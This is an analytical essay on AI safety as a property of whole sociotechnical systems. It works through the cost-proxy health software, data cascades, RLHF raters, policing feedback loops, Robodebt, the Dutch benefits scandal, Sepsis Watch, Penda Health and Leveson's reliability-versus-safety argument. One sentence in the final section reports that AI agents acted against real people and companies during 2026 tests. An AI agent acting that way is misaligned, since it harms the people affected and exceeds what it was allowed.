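The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle with transport or childcare even when they have insurance, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

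Unequal spending led to unequal selection because somebody decided to use cost as a measure of need. That decision is the best candidate for the fault in the software, because the developers controlled it and changing it removed most of the measured bias. It was also fairly reasonable, since sicker people cost more on average and the programme was partly meant to save money. Correcting it doesn't help a Black patient who gets too little care outside the programme, so the fault in the health system remains.

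An inspector could have learned from the code alone that the software predicted cost. She would have needed medical records that the software didn't use to learn that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same costs. The product would have passed a fairness test that compared predicted costs with actual costs.

The study covers only one hospital, and a count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor may go undiagnosed. If that happened more often to Black patients, the true gap was wider than the researchers measured. They also assumed, as the programme did, that the sickest patients would benefit most. The patients are from more than a decade ago, so a hospital can't use the figures to judge whether the product it buys in 2026 has the same bias. The mechanism is still relevant, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring software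 which predicts supervisors' ratings will reproduce the supervisors' prejudices in the same way.

### Data problems that compound

A bad choice of data can cause problems long after the people who made it have moved on. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, call a chain of such problems a data cascade. They interviewed 53 people who built AI for areas such as healthcare, farming and road safety in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more.

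The most common cause of cascades, which affected 54.7% of interviewees, was the difference between tidy training data and the physical world. Wind moved traffic-enforcement cameras, and a model could misclassify a drop of oil on a medical image as cancer. Cascades of this kind sometimes took two or three years to appear.

For 43.4%, the developers knew too little about the field they were working in. One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, and the patrollers told them the locations were wrong. Most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Acting on the predictions could have concentrated patrols in some places and left others open to poachers.

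"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" reports interviews with 53 AI practitioners about data cascades, which are problems with data that compound and cause harm later in a project. Conflicting rewards caused cascades for 32.1% of the practitioners. Work on models led to publications and jobs, while few people noticed or paid for careful data collection. Poor documentation between organisations caused cascades for 20.8%, and some teams had to discard whole datasets because of it.

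The causes of cascades described in the interviews are more useful than the 92% figure, which applies to these interviewees and not to AI projects in general. Sambasivan and colleagues found the interviewees largely through professional networks and relied on their own accounts, and a cascade could be anything from wasted effort to harm to patients.

Those interviews took place in 2020, and later ones suggest that the problem persists in a different form. All 15 industry participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) raised problems with the accuracy or reliability of data, yet companies still often prioritised model development. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, many of them in the car industry. They found that data problems spread even where development practices were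 mature. Each team looked after its own source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the chain that connected them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

Some teams now use models to check training data because there is too much for people to inspect. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues about a team that trained a model on labelled laser scans of roads and then ran it over the same scans. Where the model's prediction differed sharply from the label, the team assumed the label was wrong and redid it. This method finds many more mistakes than people could find by hand. But if the labellers all misunderstood the same road marking, the model will have learned their mistake, and the check won't find the wrong labels.

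### How raters shape language models

Human labour also goes into chatbots, even though their models learn mostly from existing text. Many developers refine these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version in four steps. People rank several answers to the same request, and the developer combines their rankings. The developer then trains a reward model, which scores answers to reflect those rankings, and adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

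The developer first has to choose the raters, write their instructions, and decide how to check and combine their judgements. Coyne argues that these choices depend on the raters' role. They may be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, giving evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercising some authority as representatives of the public. Raters who are asked "Which best fits company policy?" are standing in for the designers, so it makes sense to test them against answers the designers wrote. But if the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, the same test would remove people whose disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn.

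Some ratings may not express a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two datasets of ratings and removed the most inconsistent raters. The majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The developer's rule for excluding raters can therefore determine what the model learns to avoid. These results don't show that the remaining raters were right, since removing people also changes whose views count and how many votes each verdict is based on.

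A rater can also be consistent and still answer a different question from her colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. They accept that many comparisons, such as a good answer against an obviously bad one, don't raise these problems. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judgements also vary with fatigue, culture, expertise and interface design, and raters may prefer an answer because it is long, or because it is fluent even though it is wrong.

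As models have improved, developers have started paying for more specialised work. A computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for advertising copy or a financial analysis, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes one good. The 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost work to ChatGPT and then took a job through the data company Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't explain the purpose of the project, so the workers could hardly judge which mistakes would matter most to the model's users. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

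Working conditions vary widely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the US union group AWU-CWA and the advocacy organisation TechEquity, describes low pay, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards of evaluation. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that labellers in Kenya are also badly paid and that a Data Labelers Association there is fighting for better treatment. At the high end of the market, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which uses a job board's data, lists rates of up to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance in December 2026, while another platform advertised $24 in the same category. These are advertised rates, not earnings, and the category may cover quite different jobs.

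None of these reports measures how pay or time pressure affects the resulting model. Hurried people with vague instructions probably give worse ratings, but testing this would require comparing ratings of the same answers under different conditions. Low pay would be a problem for the workers even if their ratings were excellent.

### Patrols that follow the records

Once software is in use, its outputs can determine which data people collect next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with a simple mathematical model. The police have one patrol and two districts, A and B. Crime is equally common in both, but for historical reasons the police start with 10 records from A and 5 from B. Each day the software sends the patrol to one district at random, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the records. New records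 can come only from the district the patrol visits.

On the first day the patrol goes to A with a probability of 10/15, or two thirds. Since crime is equally common in both districts, the next record also comes from A with a probability of two thirds. A's share of the records will then be 11/16 if the new record comes from A and 10/16 if it comes from B. The expected share is

(2/3 × 11/16) + (1/3 × 10/16) = 32/48 = 2/3

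The same thing happens at every later step. If A has *a* records, B has *b*, and *N* is the total, A's expected share after the next record is

(*a*/*N*) × (*a* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + (*b*/*N*) × *a*/(*N* + 1) = *a*(*a* + *b* + 1)/(*N*(*N* + 1)) = *a*/*N*

This is the share it had before, and the records don't change on days when the patrol finds nothing. The expected share therefore stays at two thirds however long the patrols continue, even though the true value is one half.

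Two thirds is an average over many possible histories. In any single history, early luck moves the share up or down, and it settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(10, 5). In about 9% of histories, B ends up with more than half of the records. The share settles at one half only by coincidence, and after a few thousand records an analyst could mistake the result for strong evidence that one district has more crime.

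Unequal crime rates make the problem worse. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends nearly every patrol to the second, although a split that matched the crime rates would be only slightly uneven.

Ensign and colleagues propose to discard some records before the software learns from them. The more often the patrol visits a district, the more of that district's records the police leave out. When A gets two thirds of the patrols, they keep one third of the records from A and two thirds of those from B:

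From A: 2/3 visited × 1/3 kept = 2/9

From B: 1/3 visited × 2/3 kept = 2/9

With equal crime, both districts now add records at the same rate, so A's share of the records gradually moves towards one half. The police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts. Either way, they need to know how often the patrol went to each district, which a list of crimes doesn't contain.

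The model leaves out crimes that residents report. In the equal-crime example, a steady flow of reports that didn't depend on patrols would gradually correct the imbalance. When crime rates differ, reports weaken the distortion but don't remove it. The model also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in A, the correction will leave that bias in place. Ensign and colleagues tested it only in simulations based on Oakland, California, not with a real police force, so they explain how such a loop can arise but not how often it does.

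*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a loop that can form when developers train new language models on text that earlier models wrote. The new models can then repeat old errors and lose less common information, which researchers call model collapse. Generated data aren't always worse, though. One person Gopinath and colleagues interviewed trusted computer-generated measurements of distance more than outdoor ones, because the outdoor sensors were unreliable.

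### Whether data are only an input

A defender of the software definition can say that data are an input to an AI system and not part of it, just as a refinery isn't part of a car even though bad petrol can ruin the engine.

The comparison with petrol isn't quite right for stored data, because petrol burns away while training data have a lasting effect on the model's parameters. One of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that deleting a person's record doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. But this only shows that the data's influence is inside the system's boundary, which already included the parameters, and doesn't make the clerk who typed in the record a component.

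Whether the process that produces the data belongs inside the system depends on how the software works. In the policing example, the software sends out patrols and the patrols produce the records it learns from the next day, so leaving them out would omit half of the loop. The patrols also pass the Delft philosophers' test, since the software needs new records to keep its predictions current and the police can redesign how officers collect them.

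The billing clerks behind the health software are harder to include in the system. Hospitals would send the same bills without the software, so billing is better seen as part of the software's environment. Raters fall in between. If a company publishes a model and never changes it, the raters resemble factory workers who helped make a product. If it keeps collecting ratings to update a chatbot, they are closer to Brad, the engineer who kept adjusting a music recommender by ear.

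The objection is therefore right about many finished products, but an assessor still cannot learn enough by examining the stored data. A product owner who works with crash data told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the car's recording equipment. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack "the 10% most important crashes, which is 95% of the fatal accidents". Even if every record in the file were accurate, someone who didn't know how the cars collected data couldn't tell from the file that those crashes were missing.

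An assessor can treat the production of data as outside the system and examine it separately, much as the EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on data. She would then have to ask for the patrol logs, the raters' instructions and the engineers' reasons for discarding examples, none of which normally come with the software.

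## The organisation's rules, rollout and correction of errors

An assessor who has examined the software, its users and its data still doesn't know what happens after the system makes a mistake. That depends largely on administrative choices by the organisation that runs it, and the developer may never hear about them. The table shows these choices for the invented hospital alarm from earlier.

| Process | What the hospital decides | What can go wrong |
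|---|---|---|
| Buying | Whether to demand test results for patients like its own | It discovers the false alarms after it has paid |
| Setting the threshold | The score at which the alarm sounds | Too low a score wears staff out, and too high a score misses ill patients |
| Staffing | How many nurses are free to respond | Correct alarms go unanswered at night |
| Training | What nurses learn about the alarm's usual mistakes | They trust it where it is weakest |
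| Complaints | Who reads a nurse's report of a bad alarm | The same fault returns every week |
| Appeals | Whether a patient with a low score can get a second opinion | Nobody looks at her again |
| Switching off | Who may stop the alarm, and on what evidence | A known fault stays in use while managers argue |

Welfare agencies in Australia and the Netherlands got several of these choices wrong at once and seriously harmed claimants. A hospital in North Carolina and a chain of clinics in Nairobi used imperfect tools effectively, largely because of what their staff did.

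### Robodebt and the average fortnight

The Australian government ran a scheme known as "Robodebt" from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme came about and made 57 recommendations. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of its findings.

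By law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depended on what she had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers declared, often for a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared those totals with the income people had reported. If a person didn't explain a difference, software divided the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the result as her fortnightly income.

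The student and benefit rates in this example are invented. The student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in total. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and claims benefit. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$150. She reports everything correctly.

| Per fortnight | Actual earnings | Benefit she received, correctly | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
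|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$175 |
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$600 | A$1,000 | A$175 |

Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no income. For each of these she now appears to have received A$425 too much:

13 × (A$600 − A$175) = A$5,525

The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to A$6,077.50. She owes nothing.

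If the averages were right, the government would also have underpaid her by A$175 in each fortnight she worked, or A$2,275 in all. But the process described in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) looked for fortnights in which averaged income exceeded reported income, so it wouldn't have found any underpayment. Even if the underpayment were credited to her, she would still seem to owe A$3,250. This is because her benefit can't fall below zero in a fortnight of high income, so calculating it from her average income gives a different result from calculating it for each fortnight and averaging the results.

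The same calculation would be exactly right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so a tester who tried the software only on people with steady jobs would have found no fault in it. Many welfare recipients don't have steady jobs. Students are especially exposed to the error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an article in Austaxpolicy on a report for the inquiry. The student's employer could have prevented the error by giving the exact dates of her work, but employers only had to state the financial year.

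### Proving that a debt didn't exist

The department had already been comparing tax records with welfare records for years. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, got detailed pay records from the employer.

Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as the earlier reviews. In effect, the department had lowered its threshold for pursuing someone. The Royal Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably recovered most of the money, so there was less to collect from the additional cases.

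Recipients now had to disprove debts that officers no longer had to establish. They needed evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to get people to respond online, and it sent many letters to old addresses. It didn't warn people who confirmed their annual earnings online that it would average those earnings.

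In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. If half of those could find the right payslips, the process would correct only 20% of false debts (0.4 × 0.5). Managers who counted successful challenges would see few and might conclude that the debts were accurate. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

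A government can reasonably ask about a difference between two sets of records, and some people had been overpaid. The old reviews started from the same differences. Robodebt went wrong by treating a failure to reply as evidence of what someone had earned. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", so no officer could notice that a fortnight's supposed wages came from a job that hadn't started.

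### Five years of warnings

The department had many chances to find the error, and lawyers identified it before the scheme began.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 omitted averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary |
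| December 2016 | The national council of welfare organisations wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| Various dates | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | The department dealt with those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging in this way was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
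| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that the department couldn't establish one woman's debt by averaging | The department tried to end her court case by recalculating the debt to nil, but also sought advice from the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion about averaging | In November the minister announced that averaging alone would no longer be enough |

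The tribunal's decisions show that an appeals process can work for individuals and still leave a system unsafe. A person who won had her own debt set aside, but the software kept making the same mistake about everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, which made it easier for the department to ignore them and harder for claimants to learn that others had won. An organisation needs a way to change the rule after a successful appeal, and someone with the authority to stop the software until then.

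The department paused the online process once. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it did so in January 2017 to make improvements, then resumed after a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. The Ombudsman had found technical problems but was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers cited that report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

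The Ombudsman's review depended on information from the departments under review, and an outside check is much weaker when the people it checks choose which documents to hand over. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including the former head of the Department of Human Services.

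The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. People received demands at Christmas or first heard of their debts from a debt collector. RNZ (2025) reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

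The Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers running the settlement expect to make the simpler payments between October 2026 and March 2027, about a decade after the first wave of letters.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made several recommendations about correcting errors. It wanted the welfare agency to pause recovery of a disputed debt unless the law expressly allowed it to continue, to give frontline staff a way to report problems, and to require managers to respond to those reports. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important welfare decisions. Each of these measures would have made the averaging error harder to ignore, without any change to the code.

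### Whether Robodebt was an AI system

Robodebt probably wasn't an AI system under the official definitions. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry, which described a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who thought Robodebt was "not technically an AI system".

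The software fits the EU's exclusion of rules written only by people at least as well as a payroll program does. Officials had specified beforehand how it would calculate a fortnightly wage from a yearly total, what it would compare that wage with and what would follow, and it learned nothing from examples. One could still argue that it inferred the wage from the total and the debt from the wage.

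The gap matters because most automated decisions in the Australian federal government come from relatively simple rules, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). The paper treats automated decision-making and AI as related but distinct, and found 46 laws that authorise automated decisions. A safety regime that covered only AI would miss most of these decisions, including those made by any future scheme that averages annual income over 26 fortnights, as Robodebt did.

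A sociotechnical definition wouldn't close this gap, because it also has to distinguish AI from other software. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by regulating automated decisions, whatever technique produces them. The inquiry recommended considering such a law, with a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the process works and publication of the rules.

Australia still doesn't have a framework for automated decisions. In July 2026 the government included one among its plans, under the Attorney-General's Department. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a private member's bill from September, would create a mandatory framework.

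### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning. The tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect. A news article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, dates the system to 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, so the EU's current definition would very likely cover it.

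A high score led to a manual review, but Amnesty found that the reviewing official received no explanation of why the family had scored high. The official couldn't check the basis for the score, and might well assume something was wrong.

The consequences then depended on a rule outside the model. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,800 and the parents owe €1,200. They can find receipts for only €1,000 of their share, which leaves one sixtieth of the total bill unproven. A proportional rule would reclaim one sixtieth of the benefit, or €180, whereas the all-or-nothing rule reclaims the full €10,800. The courts accepted this reading of the law for years, until the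 highest administrative court abandoned it in October 2019.

The authority treated nationality as a sign of possible wrongdoing, but the sources differ on how. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that the model used the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", while the article in the AI Incident Database lists dual nationality and low income as major risk indicators. The two nationality criteria would pick out different people, since someone with Dutch and Moroccan passports would count as a "yes" for Dutch citizenship. The authority also used nationality in other parts of its fraud work, which may explain the difference.

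The model and the recovery rule did different kinds of harm, and fixing one would have left much of the other.

| | Model uses nationality | Model doesn't use nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Authority reclaims the whole benefit | Foreign families face more checks, and a small mistake can ruin them | Checks may be more even, but a small mistake can still ruin a family |
| Authority reclaims only the unproven part | Foreign families still face more checks, but a small mistake costs little | Checks may be more even, and a small mistake costs little |

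The right-hand column needs the word "may" because low income can act as a proxy for nationality. A model without nationality data can still lead to more reviews of migrant families if they are poorer on average.

Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a Dutch question-and-answer document, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. This is closer to the truth than Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), which gives the model too much of the blame by saying that the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, mostly from low-income families, because of the system's design. Investigators also pursued whole childcare agencies and the families who used them, and they didn't need a risk score to do so.

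The Dutch model counts as AI and the Australian averaging rule probably doesn't, but the two scandals have much in common. Both agencies expected people to produce old paperwork and assumed the worst when they couldn't. An assessor who compared only the software would have found little resemblance between the two cases.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Organisations can also make up for a tool's weaknesses. Sepsis is a dangerous complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. Duke University's hospital in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) that estimates which emergency patients are at risk.

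The developers knew that the score would help patients only if staff acted on it. In Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, the team member responsible for the rollout describes working with rapid response nurses for months to decide who would do what. From 5 November 2018, these nurses, based in a cardiac intensive care unit, reviewed the alerts and passed warnings to the emergency doctors.

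The plan covered the calls but not the work of getting doctors to accept them. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner, said that when they asked why the software had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The calls required a nurse to tell a doctor in another department that he might have missed something, based on evidence that neither of them could inspect.

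Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call what the nurses did next "repair work", because a new tool disrupts working relationships and somebody has to mend them before the tool is useful. The nurses found ways to present the warnings that doctors would accept, and dealt with the awkwardness of advising people who ranked above them. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk with Sarro and a Duke programme manager, adds that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

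The evidence comes from close observation of one hospital. For earlier research on the same project, Elish (2018) did about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Elish also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* with members of the development team (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), so this isn't entirely an outsider's view. But that closeness probably made it easier to see what the nurses were doing.

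The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that the hospital doubled its result on a standard three-hour measure of sepsis care after the launch. That measure tracks whether patients get certain tests and treatments in time, not how many survive. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effects of the model, the nurses and the extra attention everyone was paying to sepsis.

Another hospital could install the same model and get much less from it if it gave the calls to overworked nurses or a junior clerk. The nurses' time is therefore part of the tool's cost, and a hospital that compares only licence fees will underestimate it. Duke now has to repeat some of this work at another of its hospitals, where the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) lists an expansion of a second version.

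### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, was more deliberate about supporting its staff. It had already tried software that followed fixed decision trees and gave reminders about common conditions, but the rules couldn't handle the variety of patients its clinicians saw. An early language-model assistant brought some improvements. Penda also learned from it that the tool had to step in at the right moments without producing too many alerts, and that clinicians needed encouragement to use it.

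Penda and OpenAI tested the next version, called AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The software reads the clinician's notes during a visit and responds with a colour. Green means it has found no problem, yellow means a possible concern, and red means a serious one that the clinician must look at before going on, though she still makes the decision.

The study compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that using the tool throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

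This result required more than making the tool available. At first, clinicians often finished a visit with a red warning unresolved. Penda then appointed colleagues to help others use the tool, tracked how each clinician responded to it and recognised those who used it well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from more than a third to about a fifth.

That fall is encouraging but ambiguous. Clinicians were also getting used to the tool, which could account for part of it. And a visit stops being red when the clinician does enough to clear the warning, which isn't always what is best for the patient. Staff whose managers reward them for clearing warnings have a reason to act on a mistaken one, which would be a form of automation bias. The lower error rates that independent doctors found make this less worrying here, since they suggest that the advice was good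 on balance.

The doctors who rated the care worked from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so it had an interest in a good result. The model, GPT-4o, is now old. A clinic choosing a tool today would learn more from how Penda introduced AI Consult than from the exact percentages.

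### Failures of management

One could object that all four cases are about management, and that "AI system" is the wrong label for them. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the economist Nataliya Ilyushina argues that people, rather than the machine, failed in Robodebt by giving it decisions beyond its abilities, as if they had assigned a task to an unqualified employee.

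There is good evidence for this. In 2015, before the online platform existed, department staff ran a version of Robodebt by hand, and they too raised debts from employers' figures when people didn't respond. Clerks with calculators could have produced the student's false debt. The Dutch recovery rule was an interpretation of a statute, and nurses needed to be able to persuade sceptical doctors long before deep learning. Calling all this "AI" can also help the people responsible, because an algorithm's mistake sounds more forgivable than a decision to continue something they knew was unlawful.

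But the software is also needed to explain how these organisations were managed. The department had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. Officers working by hand could have applied the same bad rule, but not to so many people so quickly, and some might have phoned the student and learned that she had been out of work for half the year. Automation was also the reason the department removed those officers, since the expected savings depended on removing them.

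At Duke, the choice of model made the managers' job harder. Sarro couldn't explain an alert because the software didn't show the reasons for it. A simpler score that showed a high temperature and a racing pulse might have required less diplomacy, but it might also have missed more patients. A hospital manager can't decide how many nurses to assign, or what to teach them, without knowing how often the model is wrong and what information it can show them.

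Penda changed its software and its support for staff together, as joint optimisation recommends. This makes it hard to credit the success to AI or management alone. The tool was of limited use while clinicians left its warnings unresolved, and the encouragement from colleagues would have had no purpose without the tool.

The management reading is therefore right about where most of the blame for Robodebt belongs, and probably right that "AI system" is the wrong name for it. But it causes problems if it leads an organisation to send the software to engineers and the complaints to managers, with nobody comparing the two. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined Robodebt's business rules and concluded that they followed the law. Checking a few hundred averaged debts against payslips from employers would have shown how often the rules produced false debts. Compliance officers had made such checks for years,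 until the department automated their work.

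## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the whole system

Robodebt's software did what officials had specified and still produced false debts, while clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors with help from an imperfect language model. Safety engineers explain such cases by distinguishing reliability from safety, which people often confuse. Reliability is how consistently a component does what its designers specified. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, judged for a whole system in the conditions where it is used.

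If safety belongs only to whole systems, testing an AI model can't show that it is safe. Many people who work on AI dispute this, because a model has the same abilities wherever it runs. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted against real people and companies during tests, and investigations of these incidents give evidence for both views.

### Leveson's argument

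The American engineer Nancy Leveson has argued since the 1990s that people who build software confuse reliability with safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the argument to AI. In outline, it runs:

1. Whether a loss occurs depends on how all the parts of a system, including people and procedures, behave together in their surroundings.
2. Parts that each work as specified can still combine to cause a loss.
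3. When one part fails, other parts can prevent a loss.
4. High reliability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and a test of one part can't show that the system is safe.

A formula makes the reasoning easier to check. Let *r* be the probability that every part works as specified, *a* the probability of a loss when they all do, and *b* the probability of a loss when at least one doesn't:

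Probability of a loss = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Perfect reliability removes the second term but leaves *a*, which may be large. If *b* is small, even poor reliability does little damage. The figures below are invented.

| | Every part works (*r*) | Losses per million uses when every part works | Losses per million uses when a part fails | Losses per million uses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
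| Forgiving system | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Unforgiving system | 99.9% | 100 | 1,000 | 100.9 |

Failures are 100 times as common in the forgiving system as in the unforgiving one, but its losses are about one fiftieth as large. Perfecting every part of the unforgiving system would only reduce its losses from 100.9 to 100. According to Dobbe, Leveson accepts that reliability used to be a good guide to safety, because most accidents involved a part that broke. This corresponds to *a* being close to zero in the formula.

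Dobbe uses facial recognition to show that reliability isn't enough for safety, since a persecutor can do more harm with a more accurate system. The example is correct, but it involves deliberate abuse, so we can learn little from it about accidents. A better example is the American health software that used cost as a proxy for illness, which predicted costs accurately but still passed over sicker Black patients.

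Dobbe uses weather prediction in aviation as an example of safety without high reliability. Forecasts are often wrong, but pilots get new measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are unfavourable, and a wrong forecast isn't yet a hazard. A plane heading into a storm without enough fuel to divert is in a hazardous state, and airlines have several ways to avoid that state.

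This half of the argument applies only to parts that something else can back up. No pilot can compensate for a wing that comes off, so wings have to be extremely reliable. Whether an AI model is more like the forecast or the wing depends on how well the rest of the system can keep a bad output from causing a loss.

Nobody can write the right safety specification for a part by looking at the part alone. A hospital can't decide how many false alarms are acceptable until it knows how many nurses will be on duty. Even if one argues that any part which contributes to a loss had the wrong specification, and that reliability and safety would coincide with the right one, engineers would still have to look beyond the part to write it. Dobbe accepts that models need safety requirements, and wants engineers to derive them from the requirements of the whole system.

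### The International AI Safety Report

Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which 96 experts wrote to prepare for a summit in Paris. Its glossary had no entry for "AI system". It defined a "system" as a setup that combines models with other components, "such as user interfaces or content filters", to make an application. It defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Its examples of such outputs were dangerous information, use for nefarious purposes and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings.

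According to Dobbe, the definition of a system leaves out users and everything else that isn't technical, so it describes only a subsystem. Readers who look for remedies within that subsystem will find better filters and more model training, but they may not think of staff training, new working procedures or a ban on some uses.

Anyone using the definition can still consider those remedies. The same report recommends system safety methods, which it describes as covering organisational structures and human factors as well as hardware and software. Like NIST's framework, it gives advice broader than its definition. But the recommendation is missing from the executive summary, the part busy officials read, so Dobbe's worry about attention is reasonable.

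The definition of safety is less consistent. A criminal's use of a chatbot isn't an output, and whether a malfunction causes harm depends on what people were relying on the software to do. Dobbe thinks these examples leave room for a broader definition.

The report also concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe sees this as a finding about reliability, which leaves open whether another part of the system would catch a bad output. A model that never produced one could still be part of an unsafe service. Dobbe also objects to the report's emphasis on harm that users don't intend. Developers who know how their product malfunctions can foresee the harm, but members of the public usually can't, and expecting users to notice would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

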